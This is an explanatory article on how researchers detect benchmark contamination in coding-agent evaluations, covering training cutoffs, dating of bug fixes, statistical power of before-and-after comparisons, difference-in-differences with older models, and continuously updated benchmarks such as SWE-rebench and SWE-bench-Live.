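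Pęzik and colleagues asked AI models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and graded the answers from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The last drop fits Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025. The first seems more likely to come from a change in the questions, or in how much the web contains about later events, than from the end of an initial training phase followed by patchier updates, as the researchers suggest. Scores for models from Moonshot, Mistral and Google drop within a week of the same date, and four companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase together.

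Li and colleagues controlled for this better. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for each month since January 2023 and fitted a curve to each model's accuracy that starts at a high level, declines steadily and then stays at a low level. They call the first month at the low level the boundary. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whose stated cutoff is February 16, 2026, the boundary was June, four months later. Its accuracy fell by 46.8 percentage points between the first and last four months of the test period. Older models, released before any of those months, fell by only 3.3 points on the same questions, so harder questions can't account for the drop.

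Models also tend to know less about the months just before their cutoff. The accuracy of Claude Haiku 5.5 started to fall in October 2025 and reached a low level in June 2026, the month of its stated cutoff. This would be expected if people keep writing about events long after they happen, because the training data would then contain little about the final months. A bug fix merged the week before the cutoff may exist in only one place, while an old one has had years to be copied elsewhere. A test like this can miss sparse data altogether. The measured boundary for Haiku 4.5 was February 2025, although Anthropic's training data for it ran to July.

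Later stages of training can have the opposite effect. OpenAI says it may train on people's sessions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding agent, depending on their privacy settings. A fix that a developer wrote with Codex could therefore, in principle, enter the training data before the developer published it. None of these benchmarks includes questions about code, which a company may collect on a different schedule from news or financial reports.

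### Which date a bug belongs to

A bug fix on GitHub leaves at least four dates behind. Take an invented bug and the real dates of GPT-6 Astra. A user reports the bug on April 2, 2026, and a developer opens a pull request with a fix on April 20. The maintainers merge it on May 12, and the project includes it in a new version on June 20. Whether this is a pre-cutoff or a post-cutoff task depends on which of its dates the tester uses, and on where the tester draws the line for the model:

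| Date used for the bug | Stated cutoff (April 30) | Three months before release (June 3) | Model's release (September 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue opened, April 2 | pre | pre | pre |
| Pull request opened, April 20 | pre | pre | pre |
| Fix merged, May 12 | post | pre | pre |
| New version, June 20 | post | post | pre |

A crawler could have collected the bug report and the proposed fix in April, and OpenAI's crawl continued into May, so it might even have collected the merged code. Yet the bug counts as a post-cutoff task if we compare its merge date with the model's stated cutoff, the most natural pair of dates to use.

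To claim that a model can't have seen a fix, a tester needs to know the date the fix first became public. That is usually the day the pull request opened, but it can be the day the bug was reported. Grosse's report of the Django username bug, for example, already contained a working solution. The date recorded in a commit is a poor substitute because it comes from the developer's computer and may be well before the fix was published.

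The merge date is better for claiming that a model probably did see a fix, because snapshots of a project's main branch contain only merged code. Wu and colleagues also require the fix to have survived until the cutoff, and they acknowledge that their rule makes mistakes in both directions. If a company last downloaded the project in March but states a cutoff of April, the rule counts a fix merged in between as seen, though the download missed it. If the project rewrote a fix before the cutoff, the rule counts it as unseen, even if an older snapshot in the training data had it. They estimate that this second error affects about 10% of samples.

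The new version's release date is the weakest choice, because the fix has often been public for weeks by then. A bug with dates on both sides of the cutoff, like the invented one, is best left out of both groups.

### Three ways to draw the line

Testers can use the stated cutoff, the model's release date, or an estimate such as three months before release when the company publishes no cutoff. The measurements by Li and colleagues allow a rough check of all three:

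| Model | Stated cutoff | Three months before release | Release | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Feb 16, 2026 | Apr 9, 2026 | Jul 9, 2026 | Jun 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apr 30, 2026 | Jun 3, 2026 | Sep 3, 2026 | Jun 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Mar 2026 | Jun 2, 2026 | Sep 2, 2026 | Mar 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Jun 2026 | Jul 7, 2026 | Oct 7, 2026 | Jun 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | none | May 14, 2026 | Aug 14, 2026 | Mar 2026 |
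| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | none | Jul 17, 2026 | Oct 17, 2026 | Jun 2026 |

Using the stated cutoff leaves the most tasks to test on but is the least safe option. The stated cutoff matches the measured boundary for Gemini and Haiku 5.5 but is too early for both OpenAI models. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after it, and Sol would need about four months.

Wu and colleagues propose estimating missing cutoffs from release dates, which requires guessing a company's schedule. Subtracting three months from the release date looks adequate for the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the table, but it gives dates that are too early for Sol and Astra. Sol's estimate is April 9, but the model knows about later events. Astra's is June 3, two months before OpenAI collected the model's last training data. The estimate can also be too late. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June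 2026 with data that ended in January, according to its *Claude Fable 5* page, so the estimate would count some fixes as seen that the model had not seen. This method is tolerable for a first sorting of old tasks, but too weak to support a claim that a task is new to a model.

The release date is the only one of the three that works as a firm limit, as long as the company doesn't change the model afterwards. The benchmark SWE-rebench uses it to flag models that may have seen a task. Testers have to wait for new bugs, so they can't test a model this way on the day it comes out. Paleka and colleagues found that the gap between cutoff and release had been shrinking, so the stricter rule adds less of a wait than it used to. They also note an exception, since companies can add later facts to the instructions a model receives with every conversation. Anthropic reportedly used such instructions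 in its chat app to tell a model with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025.

### What a correct date still leaves in

Even if a tester gets both dates right and the fix is certainly not in the training data, the model may still have been trained on much of the project, an advantage it wouldn't have on a company's private code.

A model whose cutoff date falls before a bug was fixed may still have trained on discussion of that bug. Bug reports can stay open for years while users post diagnoses, workarounds and patches that the maintainers turn down. An agent in a test may get only the original report, so a model that trained on the rest of the discussion has information that its prompt leaves out.

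Programmers also reuse code, so a repository created after a cutoff can contain code that a model has memorized. For example, a new project might copy Django's old username rule, including its mistake. If a user noticed the problem in late 2026 and the maintainers changed `$` to `\Z`, every date attached to the bug would be recent, even though Django published the same fix years ago.

Finally, a model may change after its release. Li and colleagues recorded the dates of their tests on the GPT models because OpenAI may later update a model under the same name. OpenAI's training summary for Astra covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", and the model's identifier, `gpt-6-astra`, carries no date. DeepSeek puts a date in the name of its October 17 update, but the training summary that Li and colleagues found describes the base model and gives no overall cutoff for the update.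 Most companies keep a given version fixed, according to Paleka and colleagues. If a company doesn't, the model may have seen data from after its original release, so a tester needs the release date of the update instead.

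## Comparing scores on tasks from before and after the cutoff

Once testers have settled on dates for the model and the bugs, they can run the same agent on a benchmark's tasks from before and after the cutoff and compare the resolve rates. If exposure raises scores, the agent should do worse on the newer tasks. The method works on any model and needs no access to its training data. But resolve rates can fall for other reasons, and most benchmarks have too few recent tasks for testers to detect a drop of plausible size.

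### The test and the number of tasks it needs

Testers should decide how to split tasks into pre-cutoff and post-cutoff groups before they see any scores. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds, recorded every model's cutoff in a fixed list before the first run. It added 30 days to the latest cutoff, January 31, 2026, and used only contest problems that appeared after March 2. When a company gives only the month of a model's cutoff, *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) leaves tasks from that month out of both groups.

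Suppose the agent resolves a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of *n*<sub>1</sub> older tasks and *p*<sub>2</sub> of *n*<sub>2</sub> newer ones. The difference between the two rates has a standard error, its typical chance variation, of

SE = √[ *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*<sub>2</sub> ]

A test at the usual 5% level treats a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. By chance, a true difference of exactly that size would fall short half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power), the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. With equal groups, each group therefore needs

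*n* = 2.8² × [ *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) ] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

Detecting a fall in score from 60% to 50% takes about 385 tasks on each side of the cutoff. Detecting a fall to 55% takes about 1,530, and a fall to 40% only 95. Having many old tasks doesn't make up for a shortage of new ones. With 450 old tasks and 50 new ones, the smallest fall from 60% that a tester can reliably detect is about 20 percentage points.

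Many published checks are far smaller than this. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), which presents a tool for repairing security flaws, concludes that leaked data does not significantly affect the tool, based on five Java flaws fixed after its model's release. If a tool fixed three of five such flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. *SiblingRepair* (2026) uses 17 bugs that are recent only for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021. *DebugRepair* (2026) has a larger sample of 73 bugs, of which its tool fixed 35. That is good evidence that the tool can fix bugs its model hasn't seen, but it doesn't show how much of the tool's score on older benchmarks came from the model having already seen those bugs.

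Running more models on the same few tasks doesn't solve the problem. The kernel-exploit study had 16 results on security flaws published after the tested model's cutoff, but they covered only three flaws. If those three happened to be hard, every model would appear to do worse after its cutoff. The study therefore does not report a pooled comparison.

A fixed threshold does not replace a statistical test either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that warns when the resolve rates on older and newer tasks differ by more than five points. With 100 tasks in each group and a true resolve rate of 60% in both, chance alone would put the older tasks more than five points ahead over a fifth of the time.

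### Early comparisons on SWE-bench

In the original SWE-bench paper, Jimenez and colleagues compared models' scores on tasks from before 2023 with their scores on later ones. Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, while ChatGPT-3.5 rose from 0.49% to 0.77%. The scores of two models the team had trained also changed little. Only GPT-4 showed a clear fall, from 1.96% to zero, but the team had run it on just a quarter of the tasks to save money, and a model that solves one task in fifty will often solve none in a small sample.

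Jimenez and colleagues took this as a promising sign that models were not simply reproducing later versions of the code, but the evidence for that is weak. They split the tasks at the same date for every model, although ChatGPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so some of its "before" tasks were also new to it. The models also received the files that the gold patch changes, which removes one of the main ways memory could help. Finally, the scores were so low that they had little room to fall.

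In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) built a separate set of tasks from 548 issues in 11 of the 12 original projects. The issues were opened between November 2023 and August 2024, after the cutoffs of all the models they tested. AutoCodeRover, a repair agent running GPT-4o, resolved 3.83% of them, compared with 18.83% on the original benchmark. SWE-agent, running GPT-4, resolved 0.55%, compared with 12.47% on the original.

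The age of the tasks wasn't the only change that could have caused these large falls. The team removed issues that included their own solution, which had accounted for about a third of SWE-agent's successes on the original benchmark. It also checked by hand every patch that passed the tests and rejected those that didn't fix the bug, whereas the original scores counted every passing patch. About 8% of AutoCodeRover's patches passed the tests on the new tasks, so the manual check alone accounts for roughly 4 of the 15 points. The new tasks also exclude Django, the source of many of the original tasks, because its issues are not on GitHub.

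The fairest comparison in the study applies the manual check to both sets. SWE-agent correctly fixed 91 of the 2,294 original tasks (3.97%), excluding those where the issue contained the solution, and 3 of the 548 new ones (0.55%). That gap is too wide to be due to chance. Exposure to the original tasks in training could explain it, but so could harder new tasks or the missing Django issues. GPT-3.5 with a simple search tool scored higher on the new tasks, at 0.55% compared with 0.17% on the originals.

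### Popular and less popular projects

Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025), in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, split tasks at each model's own cutoff. They built a system that works out how to install a project and run its tests, so they could use many more projects than the 12 in SWE-bench. The resulting SWA-Bench contains 535 tasks from 44 Python applications, and SWEE-Bench contains 885 tasks from 366 Python projects. The SWEE-Bench projects are mostly much less popular, with a median of 365 stars (GitHub bookmarks) against 16,000 for SWE-bench.

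The researchers ran AutoCodeRover with three models on all of SWA-Bench and on 535 tasks from SWEE-Bench, and sorted the tasks by pull request date. The *p*-value is the probability of a fall at least this large if the agent were really no worse on the newer tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks after cutoff | Resolved before | Resolved after | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWA-Bench | GPT-4o | 249 | 12.2% | 7.2% | 0.027 |
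| SWA-Bench | GPT-4o-mini | 249 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 0.179 |
| SWA-Bench | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 44 | 11.0% | 9.1% | 0.348 |
| SWEE-Bench | GPT-4o | 230 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 0.476 |
| SWEE-Bench | GPT-4o-mini | 230 | 8.2% | 10.0% | 0.765 |
| SWEE-Bench | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 102 | 13.6% | 9.8% | 0.150 |

All three models scored lower on SWA-Bench tasks from after their cutoffs, but only GPT-4o's drop is statistically significant. Vergopoulos and colleagues see no such sign of contamination on SWEE-Bench and suggest that obscure projects are less prone to it. This makes sense, since developers copy and discuss popular code more.

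The numbers support it only weakly. If the six tests were independent and exposure had helped no model, there would still be about a 15% chance of at least one *p*-value as low as GPT-4o's. The usual correction for running six tests requires a *p*-value below about 0.008. Haiku also showed the opposite pattern, with a larger fall on the less popular projects. The contrast between the benchmarks therefore depends on GPT-4o, which fell 5.0 points on one and 0.2 on the other. The gap between those falls is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

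The non-significant results are also weak evidence. Only 44 tasks in SWA-Bench were newer than Haiku's cutoff, so the test could reliably detect a drop only if Haiku resolved almost none of them.

### Results from 2026

More recent comparisons mostly find no fall in scores, and some find a rise. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers*, tested agents on 229 bugs in LLVM, a widely used framework for building compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. They sorted the bugs by whether developers had fixed them before or after each model's release, and ran each model in two scaffolds, the simple, general-purpose mini-SWE-agent and llvm-autofix-mini, which they had designed for LLVM. An active LLVM developer then reviewed every patch that passed the tests.

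| Model and scaffold | Bugs after release | Passed tests, before → after | Judged valid, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, mini-SWE-agent | 14 | 20.9% → 21.4% | 7.0% → 0% |
| GPT-5, llvm-autofix-mini | 14 | 49.3% → 85.7% | 19.5% → 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mini-SWE-agent | 21 | 9.1% → 9.5% | 2.4% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, llvm-autofix-mini | 21 | 13.5% → 23.8% | 4.8% → 9.5% |

Judged by test results, both models did as well or better on bugs fixed after their release. The expert review complicates this, because it found no valid fixes among mini-SWE-agent's patches for the newer bugs. But there were only five such patches, and at its earlier rate of 7%, GPT-5 would have produced about one valid patch in 14 attempts, so zero is not surprising.

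Zheng and colleagues conclude that contamination does not appear to have a substantial effect. Their own labels don't support their suggestion that the newer bugs may include few difficult ones, since 64% of GPT-5's newer bugs are classed as easy, against 76% of the older ones. A bigger problem is that they divide the bugs by the model's release date. This ensures that the newer bugs were unseen, but not that the model had seen the older ones. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test of research agents, gives the model's cutoff as September 30, 2024. The LLVM bugs start on August 26, 2024, so most of the "before" group was probably new to GPT-5 too, and even a large effect of exposure would barely have shown up.

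Other comparisons from 2026 cover related tasks:

- *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) asked an agent to write programs that trigger known flaws in Linux, and compared 58 flaws from before its model's cutoff with 42 from after. It found that success did not depend on the cutoff. Groups of that size can reliably reveal only a difference of about 28 percentage points.
- *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?* (2026) asked models to match issues with the pull requests that fixed them. Accuracy on issues from before and after August 2025 differed by no more than 3.2 points, and none of the models did worse on the 165 issues from 2026. Matching a report to a fix in the prompt gives memory much less to contribute than writing the fix.
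- *PROBE* (2026) had agents look for bugs in code that maintainers later fixed. Instead of forming two groups, it ranked each project's bugs by fix date and tested whether the agents' finds clustered at either end. They didn't, but the test can work only if a model's cutoff falls between the first fix and the last. Three of the models have no published cutoff and may have seen every fix.
- *InteractBench* (2026) used programming-contest problems and tried many dividing years rather than one. As it moved the year forward, the average score on the remaining problems changed gradually, with no sudden drop. But each average includes all later problems, so even a sharp fall at the cutoff would have looked like a gentle slope.

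### What else changes over time

As with any comparison of seen and unseen tasks, a fall after the cutoff may have causes other than exposure.

**Difficulty** can change because of how testers collect recent bugs. Aleithan and colleagues stopped collecting in August 2024, so an issue opened that July could enter their set only if developers fixed it within weeks. Bugs that take longer to fix also seem harder for agents. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can diagnose faults in distributed systems, found that GPT-5.4's diagnoses covered less of the faulty code when the bug had taken longer to resolve (a correlation of −0.24 after adjusting for the project and the issue's age). Very recent issues will therefore tend to be easier, which could raise agents' scores on them and hide an effect of exposure to older ones.

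A change in **the mix of repositories** can lower the overall score on newer tasks even when nothing changes within any project. Suppose an agent resolves 70% of tasks in one project and 40% in another, whatever their date. If the first project supplies 80% of the older tasks and half of the newer ones, the overall rate falls from 64% to 55%. Such a shift is likely in the benchmarks built by Vergopoulos and colleagues, who took up to 50 recent pull requests from each SWA-Bench project and up to 10 from each SWEE-Bench project. A few months of pull requests can fill the quota for a busy project, but a quiet one may require years of them.

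Vergopoulos and colleagues measured which features of a task correlated with success for AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o. The agent did better when the issue named the files that needed changing, and worse when the fix was long. The issue's length and the project's age and popularity made no significant difference. Testers who want comparable groups of tasks from before and after the cutoff should therefore pay most attention to the size of the fix and how much of it the issue gives away.

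Test quality affects which patches pass. Aleithan and colleagues report that weak tests let through 31% of SWE-agent's passing patches on the original SWE-bench. On their newer tasks, an average of 68% of the passing patches from four systems didn't fix the bug. If bad patches pass more easily on newer tasks, the resolve rate will understate the agent's decline. Unfair tests on newer tasks would exaggerate the decline, which is one reason to be cautious when comparing the human-screened SWE-bench Verified with SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new issues.

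General knowledge also goes out of date. A model trained on data up to March 2025 learns the library versions and coding conventions of that time. Some of them will have changed by late 2025, and the model may do worse on newer tasks for that reason alone. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave five leading models forecasting questions about events after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions than on the later half, a pattern that testers usually read as contamination.

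Zhang and Stadie also prove that before-and-after scores alone can't separate memorized answers from legitimate knowledge that fades with time, no matter how many questions a tester uses. This also means that similar scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a benchmark is clean, since the older tasks may have been harder, with exposure raising the scores on them.

The wording of a question can hide the drop in scores that contamination would otherwise cause after the cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) generated new questions from mathematics and physics papers with known dates. On the physics questions, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout scored 2.5 to 5.1 points higher after their cutoffs. On questions made by removing words from abstracts in the same collection, the same three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after their cutoffs. The researchers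 suggest that rewriting makes it harder for a model to recognize what it has seen. Most bug-fixing benchmarks keep the original issue text, so they should reveal recall better than rewritten questions do, though this study didn't test that.

Testers can reduce some of these problems by comparing similar tasks. *Patch-to-PoC* first checked that the two groups contained similar kinds of flaws. Race conditions, which depend on timing and are hard to trigger, made up 24.1% of the older group and 23.8% of the newer one. *FIRE-Bench* compared tasks within levels of difficulty. An agent running o4-mini scored 64.6 before the cutoff and 42.1 after it on easy tasks, but its score rose from 12.2 to 20.1 on hard ones. Such reversals are to be expected with only 40 tasks divided among six groups. Each adjustment leaves fewer tasks to compare and cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

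### Using an older model to measure the drift

A tester can use a second model to measure the total effect of differences between the two groups other than exposure to the fixes, without listing each one. This method, called difference-in-differences, is standard in economics. The second model must be an older one whose training data ended before either group of tasks, so exposure cannot explain any change in its resolve rate. The tester subtracts that change from the change in the resolve rate of the newer model, which was trained on the first group but not the second.

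Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has early tasks from 2024 and late tasks from the end of 2025, and two models are tested on it in the same scaffold. The older model's training data ends in December 2023, and the newer model's ends in March 2025.

| | Early tasks | Late tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, saw neither group | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
| Newer model, saw the early tasks | 72% | 60% | 12 points |

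extra fall = (72 − 60) − (50 − 44) = 6 points

The older model's scores suggest that 6 of the 12 points come from the late tasks being harder. Without exposure, the newer model would then have resolved about 66% of the early tasks instead of 72%. In a simple before-and-after comparison, all 12 points would have looked like the effect of exposure.

Comparing the falls in two models' resolve rates gives a less certain estimate than measuring one model's fall, because it combines the chance variation in four resolve rates instead of two. If the two models' results were unrelated, an 80% chance of detecting that one model's rate fell 6 percentage points more than the other's would require roughly 2,000 tasks from before the cutoff and 2,000 from after. The number is smaller in practice because both models attempt the same tasks and tend to succeed on the same ones, but it is still much larger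 than the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

The method assumes that, without exposure, both models' rates would have fallen by the same number of points. Nobody can check this directly, because the newer model did see the early tasks. The assumption is most likely to fail when the older model is much weaker. Suppose the older model resolves 10% of the early tasks and 7% of the late ones, while the newer model falls from 72% to 60%. The older model has fallen by 3 points and the newer one by 12, so the extra fall is 9 points. But a model that resolves only 10% of tasks has little room to fall. If the late tasks instead reduce the odds of success by the same proportion for both models, the newer model should drop to about 63.5% without any exposure. The extra fall is then only 3.5 points, so the estimate depends on whether the models are compared in points or in odds.

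Zhang and Stadie ran into this problem with real models. They compared forecasts by the open model Qwen3.5-35B with those of GPT-5, which they chose because its scores changed over time in a similar way, and found no significant effect of exposure. The estimated effect rose when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo instead. A weak model's scores don't reflect the drift, so the method counts the drift as an effect of exposure. Xiao and Cheng had a related problem with data on 12 models, because the models with earlier cutoffs were also less capable. They got a stable estimate only from a benchmark released midway through the range of cutoffs, where exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

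The older model may also do badly for reasons unrelated to the bugs. In the compiler study, DeepSeek V3.2 resolved 38.9% of the bugs in one scaffold but 10.5% in the other, mostly because it kept getting the format for calling tools wrong. An older model with this problem would be a poor measure of how hard the bugs are.

Comparison with an older model, even a well-matched one, can't separate memory of a fix from other useful knowledge. The newer model in the example has learned about the libraries and project layouts of 2024, and the older one hasn't. This knowledge should help the newer model more on the early tasks than on the late ones, and the method will count that help as exposure. If the older model saw some of the early fixes, for example because its stated cutoff was too early, its score will drop too much from the early tasks to the late ones, and the estimate for the newer model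 will be too small.

Testers can look for some of these faults by comparing the two models over a period when neither had seen the tasks. If the gap between them is already changing, the assumption is doubtful. GPT-5 failed this check as a comparison for Qwen3.5-35B. Testers can also repeat the calculation with false cutoff dates, which should produce no effect.

Zhang and Stadie did this for code, using LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 dated programming-contest problems. They used problems from within 160 days of a cutoff, which left less time for other things to change. For comparison, they used models with 2025 cutoffs, which could have seen the problems on both sides of the cutoff being tested, so their scores should not have jumped there. GPT-4o's advantage on older problems was 9.0 points at its cutoff, October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points at its cutoff, April 2024.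 Neither model showed a significant jump at any of the other dates tested. This is much better evidence of exposure than a simple fall in scores after a cutoff, because a rise in problem difficulty would affect both models at the same date. However, the result applies to short, self-contained puzzles and not to repairs in large codebases.

The same kind of calculation was possible in the compiler study with GPT-4o as the older model, since it came out before developers reported any of the 229 bugs. Comparing its results on bugs reported before and after GPT-5's release could have measured drift, but Zheng and colleagues report only its overall rate. The calculation would have been of little use anyway, because the later group has only 14 bugs and GPT-4o's best rate of 12.2% means fixing one or two of them.

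## Benchmarks that keep adding new issues

Each new model has a later cutoff, so a fixed benchmark has fewer post-cutoff tasks every year for before-and-after comparisons. SWE-bench Verified has none left for current models. Scores on it also have little room to rise. Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September 2026. At that score, the model fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 102 of the 117 that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as overspecified. It either has memorized many of the missing details or is very good at guessing them.

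Developers fix new bugs every day, so a benchmark can keep adding new ones. The obstacle used to be the manual work of installing each project as it stood before the fix and getting its tests to run. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that one earlier team spent over 200 hours on this step. Two projects, SWE-rebench from the cloud company Nebius and SWE-bench-Live from Microsoft, automated it in 2025.

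### How SWE-rebench collects its tasks

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python repositories. They took the issues and discussions from GitHub Archive, a daily record of public activity on GitHub, and the code changes from full copies of the repositories. They kept a pull request if maintainers had merged it, it resolved a single issue, it changed both tests and other code, and it touched no more than 15 files. The single-issue rule excludes tasks like the SymPy one, whose tests cover three bugs but whose description covers only one. About 153,400 candidates remained after this filtering.

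A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, then picks out files likely to contain installation instructions, such as the README, and writes up to three installation recipes for each project. If a recipe fails, the model uses the error log to correct the recipe. Tasks from the same version of a project share a recipe. The method worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories, so the collection leans toward projects that are easy to install.

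Next, the pipeline runs the pull request's tests with and without the human fix. At least one test must fail before the fix, every failing test must pass after it, and no passing test may break. About one in seven candidates met these conditions, leaving 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. The pipeline also records the exact version of every library, so a later update doesn't change the result.

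A model reviews the tasks, with no human involved. The team trained Qwen2.5-72B on the ratings from OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench to predict whether a task is hard, whether its issue is clear and whether its tests are fair. On 413 ratings held back from training, it was right 81% of the time about difficulty, 79% about clarity and 67% about the fairness of the tests.

Those figures are less impressive than they look. Human raters called the issue clear in 329 of the 413 cases, so a program that always answered "clear" would be right 80% of the time. The model caught only 20% of the unclear issues. When judging the tests, it did better than always answering "fair", which would score 56%, but it still missed 58% of the unfair ones.

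For the first evaluation set, the team selected 294 tasks from 169 repositories, all based on issues from 2025. It excluded tasks whose fixes touch more than three files and tasks that the model had labeled as hard. It didn't filter on the other two labels, but it did drop tasks whose tests crash on a missing name before the fix, which should exclude cases like pylint's `get_annotation`.

Nebius runs every model itself with the same simple scaffold and prompts, so no model scores higher because of a better scaffold. Each model attempts the full set five times. The leaderboard gives the average resolve rate, its standard error and pass@5, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once. It marks a result in red if any of the tasks are older than the model's release, because the model may have been trained on them.

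### Lower scores on the new tasks

Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on their own tasks from March and April 2025:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |
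| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Every model did worse on the new tasks, and Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the Verified scores. But the two benchmarks also differ in how carefully people checked the tasks. GPT-4o's best score more than doubled from the original SWE-bench to Verified, whose screened tasks came from the same projects and years. That is a larger relative difference than any in the table, and the age of the bugs does not explain it. According to SWE-rebench's description of its method, scores may be lower than on Verified because some SWE-rebench tasks may be unsolvable or badly described.

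The follow-up paper *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) compared apparently sound tasks with tasks that a model had labeled as faulty, for example because the tests expect a name that the issue leaves out. The two groups had a similar mix of programming languages and similar fix sizes. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 22% of the sound tasks and 6% of the faulty ones, and DeepSeek-V3.2 resolved 22% and 4%.

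The choice of tasks can even outweigh the effect of their age, so that a model scores higher on newer tasks. The same paper reports that GPT-5.2 resolved 20.6% of 60 Python tasks chosen at random from a collection spanning 2014 to 2025. It resolved 64.4% of the selected February 2026 tasks on the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so it did far better on tasks it couldn't have seen. The scaffolds differed and 60 tasks is a small sample, but a 44-point gap is too large to dismiss.

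The strongest hint of contamination in the 2025 results is in the two DeepSeek rows. The March version beat the December version by 4.5 points on Verified but scored 0.6 points lower on the new tasks, which is consistent with some of the improvement coming from exposure to Verified. On SWE-rebench's January tasks, however, the March version was ahead by 2.6 points. Averaged over both periods, it leads by about one point, and the sets are too small to distinguish that from a four-point lead.

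The comparison is good evidence that Verified scores overstate how well an agent will do on new bugs from a wider range of projects, but weak evidence of how much of the gap comes from memory. Testing an older model can't isolate the effect of memory, because half of Verified's issues date from 2020 or earlier and no model from before then could work as a coding agent.

Badertdinov and colleagues also compared tasks from two periods within SWE-rebench, which removes the difference in screening. Of 13 model configurations, only GPT-4.1 scored clearly lower on the March–April tasks than on the January tasks, at 26.7% versus 31.1%. The published percentages imply that the two sets have 117 and 105 tasks, and differences of 4.4 points are common by chance in sets that small.

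### SWE-bench-Live

Zhang and colleagues built SWE-bench-Live from more popular projects, with over 1,000 stars each. Their installation tool, RepoLaunch, is an agent that runs commands in the project's environment, reads the errors and tries again. Old code often breaks with newer libraries, so RepoLaunch can install only versions that existed when the code was current. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, based on issues from January 2024 to April 2025.

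Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live, with the same settings. The agent resolved 43.2% of the issues in Verified and 19.25% of those in SWE-bench-Live. The researchers raise the possibility that agents are overfitted to SWE-bench, meaning they have become good at it in ways that don't carry over to other bugs.

Some of their other results point to harder tasks instead. The agent resolved 48% of the tasks whose fix changes fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix changes more than 100 lines or at least three files. The median fix in SWE-bench-Live changes 24 lines, compared with about 15 in the original SWE-bench.

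The agent's resolve rate stayed roughly level from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, which also suggests that exposure to the fixes didn't help it much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so it could have trained on many of the fixes from early 2024 but on few or none from early 2025. If exposure mattered much, the agent should have done better on the earlier tasks. This doesn't rule out an effect on Verified, where the fixes are years older and have had more time to spread.

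Zhang and colleagues also split their tasks by project. The agent resolved 22.96% of 216 tasks from eight projects in SWE-bench and 18.89% of 1,103 tasks from other projects, even though those projects are generally smaller. They see this as support for overfitting, but the four-point difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. Even on new bugs from the familiar projects, the agent scored about 20 points below its result on Verified. That comparison is imperfect because the mix of projects differs. Matplotlib and pylint supply two thirds of the 216 tasks and Django supplies none, while nearly half of Verified comes from Django.

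According to Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live* page, the company planned to add 50 Python tasks a month to the main test set from September 2025, while keeping a "lite" set of 300 frozen. The frozen set keeps scores comparable, but its issues date from October 2024 to March 2025, so it becomes outdated like any fixed benchmark. When Microsoft added results for Claude 4.5 in December 2025, it warned that the model might have seen the answers because the model's training data ran to July. SWE-rebench instead moves its test period forward, which keeps the tasks recent but makes scores from different months hard to compare.

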